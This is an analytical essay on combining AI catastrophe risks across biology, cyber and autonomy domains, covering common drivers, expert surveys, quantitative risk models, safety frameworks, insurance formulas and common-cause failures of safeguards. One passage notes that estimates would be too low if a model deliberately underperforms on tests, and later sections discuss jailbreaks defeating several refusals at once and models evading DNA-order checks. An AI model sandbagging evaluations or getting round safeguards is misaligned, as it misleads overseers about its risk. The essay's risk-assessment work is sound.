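Suppose all five members of a panel think three hazards are independent. One member gives each hazard a 42% chance, and the other four give each hazard 2%. The average for each hazard is 10%, so an official who assumed independence would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 27.1%. If each member is equally likely to be right, the correct figure is the average of the five members' totals, which is 20.8%, the same as in the common-driver example. Uncertainty about which expert to believe acts as a shared driver, even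 if no physical cause links the hazards. Surveys should therefore ask each person for the total chance of at least one catastrophe and average those totals.

The separate probabilities are also very uncertain. For 2030, the tournament's AI specialists gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe and the superforecasters 0.01%, while the highest estimates for single domains in the Delphi study were above 20%. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since the tournament required about 800 million deaths. But the ratio between these estimates is far larger than the ratio between 21.5% and 100%, the range that dependence between hazards allows for the Delphi total. Accuracy so far doesn't show which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions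 settled by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

### Questions that would reveal dependence

Measuring dependence requires asking respondents how one of their answers would change if something else happened. After the tournament, the organisers did this for one hazard. They asked for the chance of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070, and defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world as profoundly. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts.

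Here, AGI is the driver from the common-driver example. If extinction has a 1% chance with AGI and a 0.225% chance overall, these answers imply that the probability of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. The experts' figures imply at most a third. Yet according to Astral Codex Ten, both groups thought AGI was quite likely by 2100. They may have expected it mostly after 2070. The questions also defined AGI and extinction in slightly different ways, and the medians for different questions need not be consistent with each other. The answers therefore give some idea of how much a driver matters, but they don't show whether hazards depend on each other. To measure that dependence, the organisers would also have had to ask about a second hazard, such as an engineered pandemic, under the same condition.

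The most direct question to ask experts is how likely they would consider a biological catastrophe if they learned that a cyber catastrophe had happened. The common-driver example shows what different answers would mean.

| Illustration: chance of a biological catastrophe in the same decade | If the hazards are independent | In the common-driver example |
|---|---|---|
| With no further information | 10% | 10% |
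| After news of a cyber catastrophe | 10% | 36% |
| After news that the shared driver has arrived | 10% | 42% |
| After news of both | 10% | 42% |
| After cyber and autonomy catastrophes, with no news of the driver | 10% | 42% |

If an expert's answer rises from the third row to the fourth, the expert thinks that a cyber catastrophe would itself make a biological one more likely. The answer in the last row would be 87% if a rare driver made every hazard certain, which distinguishes that case from the example. A survey could also check for double counting by asking what share of an expert's cyber estimate comes from events that the expert also counted under autonomy.

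Survey respondents asked for the probability of a biological catastrophe "given" a cyber one may think the question is whether one would cause the other, reason that hackers do not create viruses, and leave their estimate at 10%. The question should say that the cause of the first catastrophe is still unknown and ask what respondents would infer from the news about AI models and their safeguards.

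A survey could instead ask for the chance that both catastrophes happen, which in the example is 3.56%, compared with 1% under independence. But people are poor at choosing between small probabilities. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, readers pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when answering in odds than in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, though he expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants. Asking for the chance of one catastrophe given the other should be easier to answer, because the choice is then between 10% and 36%.

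A complete description of three hazards takes seven probabilities, of which the separate estimates supply three. For 24 domains it takes more than 16 million, which is too many to ask for. Asking about a driver takes only 49 numbers for 24 domains, one for the probability of the driver and two for each domain, with and without the driver. Those numbers are enough only if the hazards are independent once the driver is known, as they are in the example. Specialists could also answer within their own fields, since a biologist could estimate the biological risk under each condition without knowing anything about hacking.

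The Delphi study provides 48 of these conditional probabilities, one for each domain in each scenario, and lacks only the probabilities of the scenarios. But its scenarios differ in government policy, which is a weak shared driver. An assessor who gave the two scenarios equal chances, and treated the domains as independent within each, would put the probability of a weapons and cyberattacks catastrophe at 16.5%. After a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the assessor would raise that only to 17.8%, because the catastrophe would be weak evidence about which policy governments had chosen. The change would probably be larger if the scenarios differed in whether model safeguards hold or fail.

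A Delphi study would suit such questions because the researchers could check each expert's answers for consistency between rounds. An expert who gives the driver a 20% chance, and a biological catastrophe a 42% chance with the driver and a 2% chance without it, should put the overall chance of a biological catastrophe at 10%. If the expert instead says 20%, the researchers could ask whether they left out another route to catastrophe or put the chance of the driver too low.

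## How AI risk models and safety rules combine domains

A quantitative risk model divides a catastrophe into smaller steps and estimates each one, while surveys have experts judge the catastrophe as a whole. People who disagree about the total can use the model to find the step they disagree about. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that estimated the chance of a reactor disaster from the chances of many smaller failures. AI researchers have adapted the method mainly for cyberattacks. Combining results across domains is harder, and company and government rules give little guidance on how to do it.

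### From a scenario to an annual loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In the cyber domain alone, their categories allow 560 combinations, so they keep the ones that have been common in the past or that AI seems likely to change most. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Because an attack usually takes several steps in a row, they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step.

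| Illustration: one ransomware scenario | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 75% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of then locking the victim's files | 30% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 60 | 135 |
| Annual loss at $2 million per attack | $120 million | $270 million |

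To estimate how AI affects a step, the researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely the step would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the attacker's model could do. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark scores to probabilities. Each expert also gives a range, and a computer simulation repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. The researchers can then make statements such as "there is a 10% chance that losses will exceed $1 billion this year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine cyber scenarios and expresses the risk of each as expected damage per year.

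In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula to compare different companies' thresholds. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculate that public access to a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. Simple, high-volume crimes such as fraudulent emails account for almost three quarters of that increase.

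These figures are much less certain than they look. The $500 billion could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the calculation ignores AI's help to defenders, and the researchers chose illustrative values for most of the other inputs. Their only strong claim is that public access would add more than $1 billion a year even at the bottom of the range.

### Where the models assume independence

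Adding up expected losses is correct whether or not the attacks are independent. Multiplying the average success rates for the steps of one attack can give the wrong answer, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose an attack has three steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%. But skilled attackers complete all three steps 72.9% of the time and the others 0.1% of the time, so the average chance of completing the attack is 36.5%.

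Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model does not adjust the chance of passing each step to the attacker's skill and neglects correlation between steps. Multiplying the chances would still be correct if each one applied to attackers who had passed all the earlier steps. In the example, those chances are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to 36.5%. The researchers define their figures this way, but for one important type of attack, the takeover of a whole network, they borrowed figures from a study of ransomware. They call the result a placeholder and leave it out of their $68 billion total.

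Assuming that alternative routes are independent has the opposite effect, making an attack look more likely to succeed than it is. Suppose the same attackers can enter a network with a fraudulent email or through a software flaw, and that skilled attackers again have a 90% chance of success with each method and unskilled attackers 10%. The formula that both research groups use for alternative routes would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%. The true figure is 59%, because attackers who fail by one route are mostly unskilled and will probably fail by the other.

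Murray and colleagues can correct for this by adding skill to the model as a common cause. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events change the probability of others. An arrow from the attacker's skill to each step makes the steps depend on one another. The common-driver example is a small Bayesian network with arrows from the driver to the three hazards, so the same technique could link cyber risks to biological ones. But Murray and colleagues have so far tested their method in depth only on cyber risks. Jackson and colleagues add that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply reliable numbers for them.

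The cyber network also leaves out an effect that its designers consider likely, which is that more criminals would attempt an attack if it became easier. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, 100 attackers each make one attempt with a 10% chance of success, and in the other, 20 attackers each make one with a 2% chance. Multiplying the averages, 60 attackers and 6%, gives 3.6 expected successful attacks, but the true average is 5.2. Dependence between the factors of a single hazard can therefore raise the expected loss, here by 44%, whereas dependence between hazards leaves it unchanged if the marginal distributions stay fixed.

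Some attacks also lead to others. For example, thieves may sell stolen passwords to a gang that uses them for extortion. Anterola and colleagues treat such attacks as separate and add them, which may count the same harm twice. They recommend replacing the sum with a tree of linked events.

Disagreement between experts can also link estimates, as in the earlier example of the five-member panel. Murray and colleagues take all the values for each simulation run from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. If each value came from a different expert, high and low estimates would partly cancel out, and the simulation would produce too few extreme totals.

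The same researchers warn that risk estimates based on test results will be too low in every domain if an AI model deliberately underperforms or testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities. They expect this uncertainty to outweigh all the others once a risk model includes it. The resulting errors in the cyber and biology estimates would not cancel out, because both would be in the same direction.

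### Why biology has no comparable figure

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They account for skill here by giving each stage a probability for attackers with a particular level of expertise, and by treating a team that has passed one laboratory stage as more likely to pass the next.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage shows why better information may help an attacker only a little. In an invented example, if AI raised the chance of success in planning from 30% to 90% but three physical stages stayed at 10% each, the overall chance would rise only from 0.03% to 0.09%. The researchers caution that some stages have several possible routes, so treating each as a single obstacle understates the risk. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a 27.1% chance of passing the stage. They also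 expect laboratory automation and specialised biology tools to weaken the physical obstacles over time.

The larger problem is a lack of evidence. Cyber modellers have records of real breaches and can run the same attack on a simulated network many times. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that modellers have almost nothing to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers the whole process, is accepted by the research community, and on which models still score below the maximum.

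The closest candidates are Anthropic's trials, which compare laboratory plans people make with and without a model's help. Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those made without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The trials were small and came without margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be chance. For these reasons the researchers do not propose a minimum threshold for biology that regulators could apply now.

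For automated AI research, they don't model harm. They suggest a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. Their work therefore gives dollars per year for cyber, no figure for biology and a rate of progress for AI research, which can't be added together.

### Reporting the worst risk

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing risks without adding them. Assessors place each scenario in one of six bands for severity and one of nine for likelihood, most of which cover a factor of ten. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. The final report gives the highest level in each group of scenarios and the highest overall. The researchers chose the maximum because an average would let many minor risks hide a serious one.

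For hazards of equal severity, the maximum matches the chance of at least one catastrophe only if the hazards overlap completely. A model with one 10% hazard and a model with three would get the same score, although the three together have a 20.8% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in the common-driver example. The wide bands make this matter less when there are few hazards. Three hazards of 3% each have a combined chance of at most 9%, which is still in the band from 1% to 10%. But 24 hazards of 0.9% each could have a combined chance of up to 21.6%, two bands higher than any one of them.

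The maximum also doesn't show the chance of several catastrophes happening together. Wisakanto and colleagues account for links between hazards earlier, when assessors look for pairs of abilities that are more dangerous in combination and write extra scenarios for them. They consider a single number for a whole system inadequate by itself because it hides how different risks would affect society, so their report also gives separate results for six kinds of damage, including infrastructure failure and harm to public health.

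OpenAI once used the same rule. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium overall because the model reached medium in persuasion, although it was rated low in the other three categories. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no overall rating.

### What companies and lawmakers require

Ziosi and colleagues found that, in their safety frameworks, developers tend to judge separately whether each risk is acceptable, and often have no stated rule for judging the total risk. This is true of the frameworks from the three companies that researchers compare most often.

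OpenAI asks, for each category that has reached a threshold, whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. Google DeepMind comes closer to a common measure, because its thresholds for cyber and for biological and chemical weapons both refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". But it applies this measure to each domain separately. A model could fall just short of both thresholds even though the total expected harm it added was almost twice the amount needed to cross one.

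Anthropic's policy, in the versions from early 2026 that Anterola and colleagues examined, has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and none for cyber. Claude Mythos Preview therefore had no cyber threshold to cross, although it completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which allow an overall judgement, but the policy gives no formula for reaching one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that the danger to society also depends on what other developers do.

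The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than these frameworks because companies that sign it agree to judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, as well as each individual systemic risk. But it doesn't tell them how to combine the risks. Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about its instruction to use "state of the art" methods, because experts don't agree on which methods those are.

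The Code also requires a safety margin, which Ziosi and colleagues say should allow for later improvements in a model, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and people who get around its safeguards. Developers often include no margin. Even those that do may have less protection than they think, because any one of these problems could use up the margins in several domains at once.

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" are acceptable. General-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra come under other parts of the Act, so Article 9(5) does not settle the question for them, but it shows that lawmakers see the overall judgement as separate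 from the judgements about each hazard.

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, instead sets a threshold for a single incident of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same threshold. The law covers help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but it has no rule for adding incidents of different kinds and doesn't settle when several events with a common cause are one incident. Two attacks that relied on the same jailbreak and killed 40 people each would exceed the threshold only if they counted as one incident.

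Insurers have fought over the same question. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had cover of about $3.5 billion for each "occurrence", so the payout depended on whether the two planes that hit the towers in 2001 were one occurrence or two. Juries decided in 2004 that the attack was one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, largely because their contracts used different wording. An AI law could avoid such a dispute by stating whether several attacks with a shared cause, such as one jailbreak, count as a single incident.

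### How insurers combine dependent risks

Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, contains the kind of formula that AI rules lack. An insurer calculates a charge for each type of risk, such as storm claims or falling share prices. The charge is the loss that the insurer should have only a one-in-200 chance of exceeding in a year. For three charges *A*, *B* and *C* with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the total is:

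total = √(*A*² + *B*² + *C*² + 2*ρ* × (*AB* + *AC* + *BC*))

The rulebook sets a correlation for each pair of main risk types, usually 0.25. Three charges of 100 give a total of 173 if each correlation is 0, 212 if it is 0.25 and 300 if it is 1. Totals below 300 reflect the hope that the worst losses will not all come in the same year.

The formula is exact for normally distributed losses, but catastrophe losses are far from normal. Suppose each hazard in the common-driver example would cause a loss of 100 if it happened, and the one-in-200 standard applies to the whole decade. Each hazard has a 10% chance of happening, so each charge is 100. With the example's correlation of 0.28, the formula gives a total of 217. But all three catastrophes happen in 1.5% of decades, which is more than one in 200, so the correct total is 300.

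| Illustration: three hazards that each cost 100 and have a 10% chance | Formula's total | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 173 | 200 |
| Common-driver example, correlation 0.28 | 217 | 300 |
| Never all three, correlation 0.28 | 217 | 200 |

The two cases have the same correlation but their correct totals differ by 100, so no formula that uses only the correlation could be right for both. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) instead describes simulating the losses under a stated pattern of dependence. The analyst can then calculate the loss that a given share of outcomes exceeds (value at risk) and the average loss in those worst outcomes (expected shortfall). The result still depends on the pattern the analyst chooses, but others can see the choice and challenge it.

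A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, and the financial crisis of 2008 showed what can happen when analysts choose a copula badly. In the early 2000s, banks and rating agencies used the Gaussian copula, which joins distributions in the way a normal distribution would, to assess securities built from pools of mortgages and other loans. The safest slice of a pool would lose money only if very many loans failed together, so its value depended almost entirely on how likely those joint failures were.

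In a Gaussian copula, events become almost independent as they become rarer, even if the correlation is high. This does not happen in the related Student *t* copula. The table compares the two copulas for a pair of events, with the correlation set to 0.5 in both.

| Illustration: chance of the second event if the first has happened | Gaussian copula | Student *t* copula (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
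| Each event has a 5% chance | 24% | 36% |
| Each event has a 1% chance | 13% | 33% |
| Each event has a 0.1% chance | 5% | 32% |

The two copulas differ moderately for common events, and ordinary data might not show which is right. They differ by a factor of six for events with a 0.1% chance. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that the rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated a 0.12% chance that top-rated securities of this kind would fail within five years, and that about 28% failed.

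Besides the problem with the copula, analysts had estimated the default rates of individual loans from years when American house prices were rising. When prices fell across the country, every loan became more likely to default, and the defaults happened together. Because the analysts had left out house prices as a shared driver, they underestimated both the marginal probability of each default and the dependence between defaults.

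Murray and colleagues mention copulas as an option when modellers can't identify what links two events, but their own cyber model includes the shared cause in its network instead. Including the shared cause is probably the better choice for AI hazards too, because experts can discuss how likely a model's safeguards are to fail but have no experience from which to judge the correlation between a pandemic and a cyberattack.

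### One overall limit or separate limits

A single limit on total risk would prevent a developer from staying just below a separate limit in each domain. It would also match the decision developers make, since they release a whole model and not its biology skills alone. Murray and colleagues would ideally compare total risk with society's tolerance for it, but they found that scenarios had to be very detailed before anyone could estimate them credibly, which left too few to cover all the ways harm could occur.

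The strongest objection to a single limit is that the harms are unlike each other. Adding deaths to financial losses requires an exchange rate, and existing thresholds imply very different ones. SB 53 treats 50 deaths or serious injuries like $1 billion of damage, which is $20 million per victim. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars, implies about $100 million per victim. The Delphi study paired a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. These thresholds probably weren't intended as exchange rates, but a single limit would need one, and the choice could change the result by a factor of a thousand.

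Ziosi and colleagues raise a second objection, that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, especially when people use it to compare different domains. Combining a cyber estimate based on thousands of real attacks with a biology estimate based on almost none would produce a number whose reliability nobody could judge. A total also makes it easier to trade one risk against another. Some engineering standards accept a new risk if it is offset by an equal or larger reduction elsewhere. On that principle, a developer could weaken its biological safeguards after improving its cyber ones, even though different people might be at risk.

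Aviation regulators have set an overall limit on risk without adding estimates together. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from an overall limit of one catastrophe caused by aircraft system failures per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each a hundredth of that limit.

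A government can divide a total risk limit among hazards without knowing how they are linked, because the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. If it would accept a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe in a decade, it could limit each of three hazards to 1%, and the total would stay within 3%. If the hazards overlapped completely, the total would be only 1%, so the limits would be three times as strict as necessary. The government would still need a complete list of hazards and a probability for each, and for biology the evidence is too weak to say whether a model meets a 1% limit. It would not need to convert deaths into dollars, as long as it defined a catastrophe separately for each domain.

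Separate limits do much less to prevent several catastrophes at once, because the chance of all three depends far more on how the hazards are linked. A regulator concerned about that outcome could ask developers the survey questions about a shared driver. Developers would repeat each estimate assuming a shared safeguard had failed, and state how likely that failure was.

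## What safeguards for one domain are worth

Many safeguards that governments can fund protect against only one hazard. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, but this doesn't protect a power grid from intruders. To choose between such safeguards and broader ones, a government needs to know how much each would reduce the total risk, which depends on whether the hazards share a cause.

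### A perfect safeguard against one hazard

In the common-driver example, one driver makes all three hazards more likely, and each hazard has a 10% chance per decade. A safeguard that prevented every biological catastrophe would lower the chance of at least one catastrophe by only 4.4 points, from 20.8% to 16.4%. Of the 100 biological catastrophes in the 1,000 decades, about 44 happen in decades with no other catastrophe. The other 56 happen in decades that also have a cyber or autonomy catastrophe, which the safeguard would not prevent. If the hazards were independent, 81 of the 100 biological catastrophes would happen alone, and the chance would fall by 8.1 points.

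The same safeguard looks much better to someone who fears several catastrophes at once. In about 42 of the 56 decades, exactly one other catastrophe accompanies the biological one, so the safeguard leaves a single catastrophe. The chance of two or more falls by 4.2 percentage points, from 7.72% to 3.56%. If the hazards were independent, it would fall by 1.8 points. The expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.3 to 0.2 in both cases, because the safeguard prevents the same 100 catastrophes.

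Dependence therefore halves the safeguard's value on one measure, more than doubles it on another and has no effect on a third. The safeguard is worth less than the 10% figure suggests to a minister who wants a decade without any catastrophe, and more to an emergency planner who has one set of hospitals to handle both disasters. Someone who wants to save the most lives should usually look at the expected loss, since preventing an epidemic saves the same people whether or not a cyberattack happens in the same decade.

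Real safeguards are imperfect, and their value falls in proportion. A safeguard that stopped half of the biological catastrophes, regardless of what else happened, would be worth half as much as a perfect one on every measure.

The next table adds perfect safeguards one at a time. The order of the domains makes no difference, because the three hazards are identical.

| Illustration: fall after each perfect safeguard | At least one, independent hazards | At least one, common driver | Two or more, common driver | Expected number |
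|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8.1 points | 4.4 points | 4.2 points | 0.1 |
| Cyber, added to biology | 9 points | 6.4 points | 3.6 points | 0.1 |
| Autonomy, added to both | 10 points | 10 points | 0 points | 0.1 |

Each added safeguard reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe by more than the one before, because fewer other hazards remain that could cause one that decade. This increase is small if the hazards are independent and much steeper if they share a driver. The reductions in the chance of several catastrophes get smaller with each safeguard. The autonomy safeguard doesn't reduce that chance at all, because only one hazard remains when it is added, and one hazard cannot produce two catastrophes.

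Because returns rise as safeguards are added, agencies that work separately can reject safeguards that are worth buying together. Suppose, with invented costs, that each of three safeguards costs as much as the government would pay to cut the chance of at least one catastrophe by 6 percentage points. Together they cost the equivalent of 18 points and cut the chance by 20.8, so the package is worth buying. But a health ministry that considers biology alone would pay the equivalent of 6 points for a cut of 4.4, so it would decline. The ministries responsible for the other two hazards would decline for the same reason.

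The problem is less severe when safeguards are imperfect. If each one stopped only half of the catastrophes in its domain, adding the three in turn would lower total risk by 2.2, 2.7 and 3.4 points.

### Toby Ord on removing one risk

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord works through the same problem for existential catastrophes, which destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, and a permanent collapse of civilisation is another. After one such catastrophe, little remains for another to destroy, so the chance of at least one is the natural measure, unlike for disasters the world can recover from.

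Ord compares risks that always coincide, risks that never coincide, and independent risks in between. He describes the overlap between two risks as wasted risk, because in those cases eliminating only one of them would not prevent the catastrophe. A larger overlap lowers the total risk, but it also lowers the benefit of eliminating any single risk.

Removing a larger risk also reduces the total disproportionately. In an invented example, independent risks of 50% and 20% combine to 60%. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 40 percentage points and removing the smaller lowers it by 10, so the larger risk is 2.5 times as likely but four times as valuable to remove. The effect nearly disappears when risks are small. For risks of 5% and 2%, which also differ by a factor of 2.5, removing the larger lowers the total by 2.6 times as much.

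Ord's estimates for the next 100 years include a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He gives 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers of human origin, 1 in 50 for a group of other human-made dangers, and much smaller figures for the rest. These add up to 19%, or combine to 17.8% if the risks are independent. His stated total is 1 in 6, or 16.7%. Mild positive dependence would explain why his total is below 17.8%, but so would rounding.

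If Ord's risks were independent, eliminating the AI risk would cut the total by about 9 points. If all the risks, including AI, overlapped as much as possible, the total without AI would be 3.3%, so the cut would be 6.7 points. If no two catastrophes coincided, the cut would be 10 points. Uncertainty about the AI estimate affects the cut far more. Ord writes that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, and an AI risk from 3.3% to 30% would put the cut between about 3 and 27 points. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even a factor of three may understate the uncertainty.

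The same post points out that Ord doesn't define "unaligned AI" precisely. The term might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or also obedient systems that people misuse. If it has the narrower meaning, a perfect alignment method would eliminate the risk from "unaligned AI" but remove only part of the total AI risk, because someone could still use an aligned system to design a pathogen.

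Ord also proposes a way to measure the importance of risk factors, his term for things that are not catastrophes but make catastrophes more likely, such as war between great powers. A risk factor's contribution is the total risk with the factor at its present level minus the total risk with it at its lowest possible level. In the common-driver example, the driver contributes 20.8% minus 5.9%, or 14.9 percentage points, more than three times as much as any one hazard.

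### Acting on the driver

A government that could not remove the driver might still make it less likely.

| Illustration: common-driver example | At least one | Two or more | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new safeguard | 20.8% | 7.7% | 0.3 |
| Perfect biology safeguard | 16.4% | 3.6% | 0.2 |
| Driver half as likely | 13.3% | 3.9% | 0.18 |
| No driver | 5.9% | 0.1% | 0.06 |

Halving the driver's probability reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe and the expected number of catastrophes more than a perfect biology safeguard would, but it reduces the chance of two or more slightly less. To match the biology safeguard, a government would have to make the driver 29% less likely on the first measure, 42% on the second, and 55% on the third. These reductions are large, but they are not obviously harder to achieve than a perfect biology safeguard.

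Measures that act on the driver can also help against hazards that nobody has listed. Ord gives unforeseen dangers the same probability as engineered pandemics, and a DNA check does not help against them. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests broad work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, may be among the best responses to such dangers.

But the driver in the example is partly a useful skill. OpenAI markets GPT-6.2 Astra for its ability to do long, multistep work. It advertises a gain of nine points over GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific tasks at a computer, and more than twice the pass rate of a leading competitor on legal assignments. Weakening this skill would take it away from the lawyers and scientists who pay for it, and from people who use it to repair software or develop vaccines. Almost all the loss would fall on people who were never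 going to cause harm. If rivals kept the skill, the chance of the driver arriving might hardly change.

Delaying the driver is a milder way to act on it. OpenAI confirms in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its requirements slow the pace of releases. In the example, a driver delayed by a few months still arrives in the same decade, so the delay helps only if the developer uses the time to strengthen safeguards or defenders use it to prepare.

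The driver also has two parts, a capable model and safeguards that fail. A developer could halve its probability by making the safeguards half as likely to fail, without reducing the model's skill. That has drawbacks too, but they seem smaller. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, reports that models that refuse more dangerous requests often also refuse harmless ones, such as designing a cancer vaccine. In LatchBio's tests, however, xAI's Grok 4.6 detected malicious intent without refusing any harmless requests.

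SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes the trade-off between refusing hazardous questions and answering harmless ones as "real but bounded". After Google changed the safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's refusals of hazardous biology questions rose by almost 30%, and it answered harmless ones at least as often as before. SecureBio thinks a better definition of the line between dangerous and harmless knowledge could remove much of the remaining trade-off.

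### Protections that fail together

Strengthening safeguards often means adding more of them, but an extra safeguard is worth less if it fails when the others do. Nuclear engineers met this problem early because they install duplicates of vital equipment. In a common-cause failure, a single cause defeats several protections that people had counted as separate. For example, two backup pumps might both fail because the same technician adjusted them wrongly.

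*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, distinguishes the root cause of a common-cause failure from the coupling factor, which is the thing the items share that exposes them all to that cause. If one technician makes the same wrong adjustment to several items, the adjustment is the root cause and the shared technician is the coupling factor. Other coupling factors include shared designs, software and procedures. A cascade, in which one broken pump overloads the next, doesn't count as a common-cause failure.

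K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and it may still be the most widely used method across industries. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a protection's failures that come from a shared cause and so hit every duplicate at once. If each of two protections fails with probability *p*, then:

P(both fail) = *β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)²

The term before the plus sign is the chance of a shared failure, and the term after it is the chance that two separate failures coincide. If each protection fails 1% of the time and no failures share a cause, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of failures share a cause, shared failures contribute 0.1% and coincidences add about 0.01%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent protections.

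Adding a third identical protection would hardly help. With the same beta factor, it would lower the chance of total failure from 0.108% to 0.100%, and no number of further copies could bring it below 0.1%. To lower the chance further, engineers have to make the shared cause rarer or reduce what the protections have in common, for instance by using equipment from different manufacturers.

Rausand and Lundteigen describe two checklists for estimating the beta factor. One, from an international standard for safety equipment, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training, and gives values between 0.5% and 10%. An older one, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives 30% if the equipment gets the worst mark on every item. Critics find some of the standard's questions ambiguous and its scores arbitrary.

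The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. Ma writes in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, which allow a shared cause to disable only some of the copies. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* estimates the parameters for these models from reports of real equipment failures, and its 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. Nobody has a comparable record for AI safeguards, so the 10% in the calculation is only an illustration.

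Another reason to expect AI safeguards to do worse than pumps is that pumps fail by accident, while attackers look for weaknesses and can try again. If two protections fail together on 0.01% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through. If they fail together on 0.11% of attempts, the chance is about two-thirds. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from each one or keep repeating a method that cannot work.

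### Safeguards that rest on one model's refusals

The same formula applies when each of two hazards has its own safeguard. Suppose a model's refusals fail 1% of the time for dangerous biology requests and 1% of the time for dangerous cyber requests. Both refusals come from the same training of the same model, though the developer may count them as separate safeguards. If half of the failures had a shared cause (an invented figure), both refusals would fail together 0.5% of the time, fifty times as often as if they were independent.

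A shared failure also changes what a safeguard for one domain is worth. In the common-driver example, 84 of the 100 biological catastrophes happen when the driver has arrived, and the driver includes the failure of the model's safeguards. A biology safeguard that worked only without the driver would therefore prevent at most 16 of the 100. It would cut the chance of at least one catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points instead of 4.4, and the chance of two or more by less than a tenth of a point.

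Protections outside the model, such as checks on DNA orders, should hold up better than safeguards built into it. Their effectiveness still depends partly on model capability, because a capable model without safeguards can score well on tests of evading those checks, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

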